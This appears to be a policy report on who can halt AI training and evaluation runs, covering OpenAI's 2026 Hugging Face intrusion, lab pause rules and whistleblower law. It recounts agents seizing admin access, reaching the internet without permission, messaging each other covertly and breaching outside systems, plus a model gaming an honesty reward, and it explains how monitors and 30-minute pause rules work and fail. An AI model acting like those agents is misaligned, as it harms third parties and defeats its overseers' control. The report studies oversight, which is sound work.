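Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also mainly sets conditions for releasing a model. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company reviews the case for its safety before an external launch. For some capabilities that could speed up AI research, it also does this review before large-scale internal use. The company's governance bodies decide whether the case is good enough. Like the other frameworks Perez examined, it gives poor guidance on what to do when someone sees a running model misbehave.

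### OpenAI's decisions before and after the intrusion

OpenAI took four days to connect the July 2026 intrusion with its own agents, but it acknowledged in an August technical report that its staff had seen parts of the danger weeks earlier.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw instances of internet access that the company had not allowed. OpenAI does not mention a stop at that point.

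On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an evaluation of hacking ability, in which agents were using an internal software store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The responders had correctly identified which run was responsible and much of what its agents were doing. They could apparently have had it stopped, and pausing one evaluation would have cost little compared with shutting down a refinery unit. OpenAI doesn't explain why they gave the advice they did. They may have found the alert less alarming than one from another run because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking.

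A pause would also have given them time to investigate further. The agents had taken administrator control of the software store the day before, but responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had knocked it offline.

On 5 July responders took the compromised store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the system, blocked the weakness they had found, and resumed the hacking evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet.

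OpenAI stopped and restarted this work before the intrusion, but it treated the problem mostly as a damaged server. According to the company, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet the internal team had seen the board in May, and the responders had seen it on 27 June. Similarly, on the Deepwater Horizon, one BP leader did not know what the other knew about the pressure test.

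California's refinery rule would have required a safety review before a restart, and workers who knew the process would have taken part. An equivalent review at OpenAI might have included someone from the team that noticed the internet access in May. That person could have asked why the agents kept looking for a way out, which repairing the server did not explain. OpenAI's account of the restart does not name anyone who approved it.

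Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

A new alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluation runs. The stop came too late to prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face, but it may have prevented further damage, because agents had just gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and blocked any further runs of the evaluation.

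The 27 June, 5 July and 19 July alerts all came on weekends. Whoever is on call usually makes the first decision then, rather than a company's senior safety staff.

OpenAI needed ten days to find and stop every copy of these research models, much longer than it took to decide to stop. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with this family of models was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another saved version that it had missed. Unlike a driller, who can see whether the drill is still turning, OpenAI had to search for what was still running. Because of this delay, it began building a tool to identify and halt evaluations across the company.

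OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have". "Should have" seems right, at least for 27 June.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's main change to its stop procedure is a rule about who has to prove what. It described the rule on 18 August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It works in these steps:

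1. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its written reasoning.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern.
3. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour.
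4. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's rule in August resembled an andon cord in that work had to stop unless somebody cleared the problem in time. But it still relied on a person to pause the run, whereas a Toyota line stops automatically.

Several news reports made the rule sound stronger than it was. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes an automatic pause if staff cannot resolve the alert in time. According to OpenAI's own documents, the company was still building automatic termination for cases where the people it paged did not respond quickly. Until that was ready, a run could continue if nobody responded to the page.

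The new rule substantially changed the burden of proof. On 27 June the responders asked whether the run needed to stop and decided that it didn't. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false. Their own investigation had found real misuse of the software store, so under that rule they should have paused the run.

They might still have avoided a pause by defining "false" broadly. Someone who thinks an agent in a hacking test is only doing what the test requires could call the alert a false positive, even though the agent did what the monitor detected. Anthropic has had a related problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in training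 longer than they should have. Anthropic has been tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning, and OpenAI's rule needs equally clear criteria.

The two 30-minute periods add up to about an hour between the system surfacing a concern and the expected pause. Whether that is fast enough depends on how early the system detects the problem. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time. But the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the incident is a favourable test, and a different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to detect.

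The monitors also rely partly on the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in their reasoning. The detectors that inspect internal activity and the checks on agents' actions should make the system less dependent on honest reasoning.

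Monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models being monitored (their inference compute). If agents in an evaluation occupy 1,000 chips, monitoring them takes roughly another 200. The percentage applies only to the monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's computing, and it varies considerably between tasks. It is still a large share to devote to noticing problems, though NUMMI's one team leader for every five to seven workers was a comparable proportion.

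False alerts add to the time lost. If a run that operates around the clock has ten false alerts a week and staff pause it for an hour each time, it loses about 6 per cent of its running time. That would often be acceptable under the expected-cost rule if a missed alert could lead to an intrusion at another company. A hundred such alerts a week would stop the run for more than half the time, and staff would be under heavy pressure to dismiss them.

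The rule also gives researchers less power to stop a run than it gives the monitoring software, which matters when the software misses a problem. As OpenAI describes it, the 30-minute deadline applies to alerts from the monitoring system. When an employee notices something, the company promises to assess the report and escalate it appropriately, but it does not promise to pause the run if nobody proves the employee wrong. The late May warning came from people, though today's monitors would probably catch the same behaviour, because OpenAI now requires them for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, use tools.

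OpenAI also promised to clarify "decision rights", including who can pause or terminate a run and who can approve restarting it. The promise implies that these powers were not clear enough in July. Offshore operators have to decide in advance who can approve a restart.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

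It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well, which can teach the model to cheat. The announced pause did not cover pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.

OpenAI slowed down more than the two weeks suggest. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued so that researchers could test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. Many tasks involving Astra, then its next major model, were also waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which makes sense because a blanket stop would also have delayed the research needed to restart safely.

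OpenAI slowed development of Astra, which had not taken part in the intrusion, after deciding on 7 August that the model might have Critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. The framework could therefore slow development as well as release, though only after tests had produced evidence of a very dangerous capability.

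OpenAI has not named the people who decided on the two-week pause. Its incident teams reported regularly to executive leadership, and its framework leaves the final decision on safeguards to leadership, so senior executives almost certainly approved the pause.

Anthropic paused work too, after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during outside testing. It disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Anthropic stopped outside evaluations of unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models.

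Other reinforcement learning apparently continued, so Nolan's description of a pause in "training of unreleased models" is too broad. By 31 August, when Anthropic disclosed the pauses, both kinds of hacking evaluation and most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor. Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not say who had made the decision.

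When its new monitor for evaluations detects an attempt to escape the test environment, or unexpected internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. This is safer than waiting up to an hour for a human decision. But the monitor ends only that task, and someone still has to decide whether hundreds of other tasks in the same evaluation should continue.

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own pause had very probably begun by then, since it lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of August. Outsiders could not have known about the pause until Anthropic chose to disclose it.

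Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed predictable and verifiable slowdowns, "not just ad hoc decisions". The criticism is fair because in February Anthropic had weakened its written commitment to pause and then paused anyway, so the decision depended on the judgement of whoever was in charge.

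Anthropic had already shown that a lab can stop a run without losing much work. In February, during reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model addressing comments to a "reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier saved copy and changed the environments before continuing. This resembles an andon stop more than a safety halt, because nobody was in danger and the aim was to fix a defect before further training built on it.

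In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than its reviewers could check them, and it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which might teach them to conceal that reasoning. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could obtain by cheating. It reinstated these environments only after they had been fixed.

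The problem had built up gradually, and the freeze set a fixed condition for restarting that Anthropic's reviewers could check. The freeze did not prevent the summer's incidents. Anthropic says some flawed environments got through, and suspects that they contributed to the incidents. The company had also paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations.

### Changes since August

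OpenAI's Preparedness team had assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team at the end of July, less than three weeks after the intrusion. OpenAI denied this on 18 August and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

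Both sides agree that different senior staff now handle different risks, so they mainly disagree about whether what remains should count as a team. The reorganisation did not itself change who can stop a release, because under the framework the Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides, but it could affect the quality of their information. The May and June warnings show what can happen when different groups each know part of a problem. Dividing responsibility by subject could make that more likely unless Jain's office brings the evidence together.

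In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, after finding that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that Astra had, which means the company was still working out its rules for Critical models when it already had one.

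By November, OpenAI had made stopping faster. A Japanese news report summarises safeguards that OpenAI published on 18 November (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The company trains models in environments without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

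The automatic stop is a major improvement on the August rule because it does not depend on anybody waking up. It would also have applied to the disallowed internet access in late May, if the monitoring had detected it. The 35-second stop addresses the problem OpenAI had in July, when it spent days finding what it had to shut down. It would not have helped on 27 June, because nobody gave the order.

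On 9 November OpenAI also announced Control Room, listed on its *Safety* page as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". It sounds like the tool the company had promised in August. How much it changes an ordinary researcher's position depends on who may use it. If only the response team can, it would still be useful, but it would be closer to a refinery operator's shutdown power than to stop-work authority.

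None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appears to have published a policy that gives every employee the right to halt a run. OpenAI's frameworks let any employee report a concern, and its 30-minute rule lets the teams that are paged pause a run. Under OpenAI's published rules, a researcher outside those teams who saw disallowed internet access that the monitors had missed could report it, but someone else would decide whether to stop the run. Anthropic's August account describes automatic stops and company decisions, but no individual right to halt a run.

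## Legal protection for AI staff who object, refuse or report

American law gives AI staff some protection when they report a danger in a run, less when they refuse to work on the run, and almost none when they interrupt it without permission.

California's SB 53, the newest of the main laws, took effect in January 2026. Congress has also been considering the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| Law or bill | Reporting | Refusing to take part | Halting a run |
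|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the act | None | None |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Protects employees who report breaches of the law | Protects refusal to break the law | None |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Protects reports of illegal acts and of dangers to the public | Protects refusal on the same grounds | None |
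| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Would protect reports of breaches of federal law and of badly handled dangers | None | None |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Protects reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act | None | None |
| British Employment Rights Act 1996 | Protects reports of danger to anyone's health or safety | Protects some refusals when danger is serious and imminent | Possibly, in the same circumstances |

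### OpenAI's exit contracts

The campaign for a law specifically for AI staff grew out of a dispute over contracts. In 2024 OpenAI wanted a departing researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

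In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They argued that whistleblower laws didn't help much because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared were legal.

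The signatories asked companies not to enforce such agreements against people who criticise them over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and outside experts. They did not ask for a right to refuse work or to halt a run. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted the full letter.

LawAI, a legal research institute, says the contract dispute helped persuade lawmakers that AI staff needed new protection. SB 53 now bars frontier developers from making contracts that prevent certain employees from warning the authorities. But it does not forbid contracts that stop former employees from criticising the company in public, like the one OpenAI wanted Kokotajlo to sign.

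### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to meet the computing threshold, and only OpenAI as meeting both. Other companies may have crossed the thresholds since then.

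The strongest protection covers only some of the AI labs' staff. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI points out that this could mean anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. An engineer who keeps training runs going might be the first to see a problem and still not be covered. The offshore stop-work rule, by contrast, covers everyone on the platform.

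California's AI whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of contractors from coverage among the amendments to the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

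A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

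The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists. But someone certain of a danger that they expect to kill 40 people would still fall below the threshold. As LawAI argues, the size of the harm from a new kind of AI failure is extremely hard to estimate, so people may keep quiet because they cannot tell whether their concern is big enough.

The OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face shows how much the threshold leaves out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state about it. The intrusion caused no known deaths or injuries and apparently nothing close to $1 billion in damage. That explains the lack of a reporting duty better than one reason KQED gave, which was that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion concerns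 models that deceive their developer during a test designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking.

An employee who had warned a manager in May about the agents' internet access would have faced the same difficulty. SB 53 protects employees who warn managers or the state, but only if they reasonably believe that the danger is catastrophic or that the company has broken the act. A report of unexplained internet access might meet neither condition, even though it is the sort of early warning a company most needs.

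Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Covered employees need only good faith to use that channel, but LawAI notes that protection from retaliation also requires reasonable cause. If a company works out who sent an honest but poorly founded report, the sender may have no claim under SB 53.

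It is also unclear what California would do with a report. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a company has broken no law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports from companies, has no clear power to make them change their behaviour. A run could therefore continue even if an AI engineer convinced the attorney general that it was dangerous. In Canada, by contrast, an official who agrees with a railway worker can order the employer to remove the danger.

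The remedies for retaliation are better. As in nuclear cases, an employee who sues need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. A judge can also grant a temporary order before the case ends if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Someone who has just lost a job could therefore get help much sooner than the Arkansas yardman, who waited two years.

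The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat, since a successful plaintiff can also recover legal fees.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, still protects any employee, covered or not, who reports a breach of SB 53, such as a misleading public statement about a model's risks. But it does not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law.

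### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and a companion bill was introduced in the House. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

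The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law connected with AI, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. The danger must be "substantial and specific", a standard that federal employees have used for decades, but it need not threaten 50 people or $1 billion in property. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the bill to SB 53 because it protects more people and more kinds of reports.

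But the bill protects reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a danger, not reports of the danger alone (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want to remove that condition. Suppose an engineer warns that agents may escape from a test, and the company holds a meeting and adds one more monitor. If it later fires the engineer for going to a regulator, it can argue that it responded appropriately and that the bill therefore doesn't apply. The engineer would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate.

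An employer should arguably get the first chance to fix a hazard, and OSHA's rule on refusing work requires workers to ask the employer to do so where possible. That rule is simpler, though, because it depends on whether the employer corrected the danger.

The bill would protect staff who report to a supervisor, the US attorney general, a regulator, the police or a member of Congress, but not those who report to the press. An employee who won a retaliation claim could get the job back, double back pay with interest and compensation for other losses. Employees would have at least six years after the retaliation to file a claim, compared with 30 days under section 11(c).

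Double back pay may still not cover the largest loss. AI companies pay many staff partly in shares that employees can sell only when the company arranges it. If a researcher with a $400,000 salary and $2 million in unvested equity were out of work for a year, double back pay would be $800,000, or 40% of the value of the equity. Courts have not settled whether such laws cover unvested equity, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention it. They also want the bill to forbid retaliation through an employee's immigration status, since losing a job can force a visa holder to leave the country.

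Confidentiality agreements would remain a problem too. The bill would stop a company from enforcing one against someone who had made a protected report, but would not punish the company for asking employees to sign it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that broad agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. The Securities and Exchange Commission can already fine companies just for imposing such agreements, and one company paid $18 million.

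Outside evaluators also lack clear protection. A researcher whose employer tests a model for an AI company without pay may see that the company has reported only its better results. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly protects that researcher from the AI company, which can withdraw access to the model.

The bill does not protect refusal to work, and the version attached to the defence bill is so similar that it probably doesn't either. In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues published a proposed amendment that would protect staff who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state law on AI. This is a modest step towards a right to refuse, because an engineer asked to do something dangerous but legal would still have to obey. The amendment also would not let anybody order a pause.

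Three of the four people who wrote the July proposals also wrote the August article, and they want Congress to pass the bill, so their favourable view of it is not independent. Their specific criticisms are more persuasive, because most concern a protection that the bill lacks but another law already contains.

Another proposal in Congress could weaken state protection. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so whether its employee provisions stayed in force would depend on the wording of any exceptions.

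### European whistleblower rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and since 2 August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act. It also covers contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. LawAI considers the protection of relatives important in a place like the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

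The directive protects people who report breaches or likely breaches, but not those who report dangers that involve no breach. This limit matters less than it would in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. An engineer who thinks a developer is ignoring such a risk can therefore often report it as a breach.

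The EU directive lets staff go to the authorities without telling their employer first. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent, which neither SB 53 nor the American bill allows. If a company then punishes them, it must prove that it had another reason. However, each country sets its own penalties and court procedures, and the directive does not protect staff who refuse to work on a model. It also does little for most employees of the leading developers, who work in the United States or, in Google DeepMind's case, largely in London.

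### Why refusal fits safety law poorly

Workplace-safety law is written for workers who are close to the danger. In *Whirlpool*, maintenance men refused to step onto a screen that a colleague had recently fallen through. An AI engineer who refuses to start a run, however, is usually trying to protect strangers, perhaps in another country, from a harm that may never happen.

Suppose a manager tells an engineer to start a hacking evaluation, and the engineer thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that the agents will escape and do $500 million of damage to other companies. The expected loss is $2.5 million, so if a day's delay would prevent the escape and cost $100,000, the expected-cost rule favours waiting. But OSHA's regulation would almost certainly not protect an engineer who refused to start the run, because nobody at the workplace faces death or injury. Labour law might not protect a whole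 team that refused together, since it covers action over the team's own working conditions. SB 53 does not cover refusals, and it might not protect a report either, because the possible damage is below $1 billion.

Proving the danger would also be difficult. A court can inspect a wire screen or hear from witnesses who saw a worker fall, but it would need expert testimony to judge whether a 1 in 200 estimate was reasonable. Few people outside the company would have used the model, and the experts might disagree by a factor of ten. A danger that might appear only after months of further training is also hard to call imminent.

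Some laws not written for AI fit better. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would break the law. SB 53 makes this protection more useful by requiring the largest developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. If a framework requires certain safeguards during development and a manager orders a run without them, an engineer who refuses may have a good claim.

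However, the engineer would have to be right that the activity would break the law. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeals court held that a reasonable belief is not enough. The claim would also depend on how precise the framework was. When a company replaces a firm promise to pause with a vaguer one, as Anthropic did in February, its staff have fewer orders they can safely refuse. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

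New York law protects workers who refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the activity is illegal. An engineer at an AI company's New York office may therefore have more protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

British law comes closest to protecting someone who halts a run. Under section 100 of the Employment Rights Act, an employer may not dismiss an employee for taking "appropriate steps" to protect other people from a danger that the employee reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a case about a chef who refused to cook food he thought unfit to eat, an appeal tribunal held that "other people" includes the public.

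An engineer could argue that pausing a run was an appropriate step if agents were already attacking another company's computers. The argument would be new, and a tribunal might reject it if the engineer could have called the security team instead. Section 100 also would not give the engineer access to the controls. But for an employee at Google DeepMind in London, Section 100 is probably a stronger basis for acting than anything in SB 53.

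### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter they had sent to the company's leadership and safety oversight groups. OpenAI replied on X the next day that a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

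OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out". It did not identify the information or explain what the researchers had done with it, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

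The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements to its staff and the public about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

These accounts are partly compatible, because OpenAI could have found a real breach of its information rules in messages that the researchers considered part of their safety work. To decide who was right, an outsider would need to see the messages, the rules, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material.

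Even if Korbak's account is correct, SB 53 might not protect him. METR is a private nonprofit, and the act protects reports only to government authorities and to certain people within the company. The federal bill has the same limit. OpenAI could not lawfully use a confidentiality policy to punish a covered employee for a protected report to the attorney general, but SB 53 does not stop it from using one to punish an employee for messages to an outside evaluator. This is a serious weakness, because an evaluator investigating an incident needs frank answers from the staff involved.

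Neither side said that the researchers had refused or halted work, so the case does not show how well the law protects people who do. It also cannot show that OpenAI retaliated. Sayidali and colleagues describe similar uncertainty about why OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denied.

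People can reasonably fear a chilling effect without proof of retaliation. A colleague who knows only that three safety researchers lost their jobs after sharing information may share less, even if the company has never punished anyone unfairly.

Being hard to replace also protects some researchers. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), summarising an Axios report, describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and researchers who publicly criticise their employers' decisions. That bargaining power belongs mainly to the most sought-after people, so others, such as a junior engineer on a work visa, need legal protection much more. It could also disappear if companies found it easier to hire replacements.

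From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees. The summary should give the first official evidence of how often AI staff use SB 53, but it will not include warnings that staff gave only to their managers or decided not to give.

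## Proposals to let AI staff halt work, and the objections

American law gives AI staff no power to stop a run, and few people have proposed in detail how such a power should work. The most detailed proposal is for a hypothetical government AI project. Others have suggested an andon cord for models already on the market, or a simultaneous walkout by researchers at several companies.

### An andon cord for released models

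*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) discusses what a developer should do when a model it has released turns out to be dangerous. It covers only models that customers reach through the developer's own systems, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. The developer could block some users, cap the number of requests, remove a feature or shut the model down.

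They mention the andon cord as a way to share the authority to shut a model down. They point out that Amazon has adapted the cord for customer service, where support agents can withdraw a product from sale when buyers report defects. Amazon's version is probably a better precedent for released AI models than the car factory's, because a support agent who reads the same complaint twenty times in a morning may know about a fault before any engineer does, even without knowing its cause.

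O'Brien and colleagues let each AI developer decide who at the company should have the authority to halt work. They ask for a written plan that names the decision-makers and covers what happens if the senior ones are unavailable.

Halting a model becomes more harmful as customers come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before anyone had built much on either. Shutting down a model that runs part of a hospital could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers and safety-critical customers to agree on a fallback, such as an older model or human operators. With a fallback ready, customers might only have to use last year's model for an afternoon if a support agent halts the current one.

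They also describe how pauses worked in COVID-19 vaccine trials. An investigator who saw a participant fall ill had to tell the company, which had to tell the regulator and an independent safety board. If the company or the board found the case worrying, the trial paused. The board then investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators reviewed the recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to continue one of its trials. The investigator could not halt the whole trial alone, but outsiders saw the report and had a say in the restart. The AI labs' published rules appear to include nothing comparable.

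### A halt right for every technical employee

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) goes much further. It assumes that the US government has taken control of the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. It takes no position on whether the government should do so.

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run immediately. Grounds for a halt would include the model trying to break out of its training environment or being persuasive enough to manipulate the people overseeing it. To carry out the halt, the employee would need to go through only one designated person. Senior staff would take turns in this role. While on duty, they would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to talk people out of stopping it.

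The employee would then have to justify the halt, for example by sending a report to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams within the hour. If the threat seemed credible, the case would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. If nobody had settled the matter at a lower level, the board would decide whether to extend the pause or resume training.

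This arrangement closely resembles offshore stop-work authority, since anyone can call a stop, someone else carries it out, and a known authority decides on the restart. The contact person helps because most researchers don't have the permissions to shut down a large run themselves, but a single contact may be asleep when someone calls a stop.

One remedy would be for an AI project to have the run stop automatically if the contact person does not answer within, say, two minutes. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book contained a similar default. Perez describes the small explosive charges that British railway staff clipped to the track to warn an approaching driver. Under the 1898 rules, a driver who heard one explode had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

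The industrial precedents Hastings-Woodhouse relies on are weaker than the plan. Pulling Toyota's cord calls a team leader before the line stops, and reviews have not found that crew resource management made flying safer. But the plan correctly notes that the right recognised in *Whirlpool* would only let a contractor decline to work, so a project-wide halt would need new authority.

A project worried about sabotage could instead allow staff only to request a pause. The compliance or risk-monitoring team would have to review each request within a short period while the run continued. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the choice depends on how quickly a loss of control could happen. An AI system might improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or minutes. This is speculative, but nobody has ruled it out, so letting all staff pause a run immediately is the most cautious policy.

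An incident at OpenAI on 27 June gives a less speculative reason to prefer the stronger version. The on-call staff advised that a misbehaving run did not need to stop. If a colleague could only request a halt, people in much the same position would have had to make much the same judgement. With a right to halt the run, a colleague who disagreed could have paused it for an hour to show them what they had missed.

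### Seeing a danger and being able to stop it

Perez treats stopping a system as more an institutional problem than an engineering one. Any stop requires something people can physically interrupt, someone with the authority to interrupt it, and evidence that justifies the interruption. Lawmakers also have to decide whose knowledge counts and under what conditions the system may restart.

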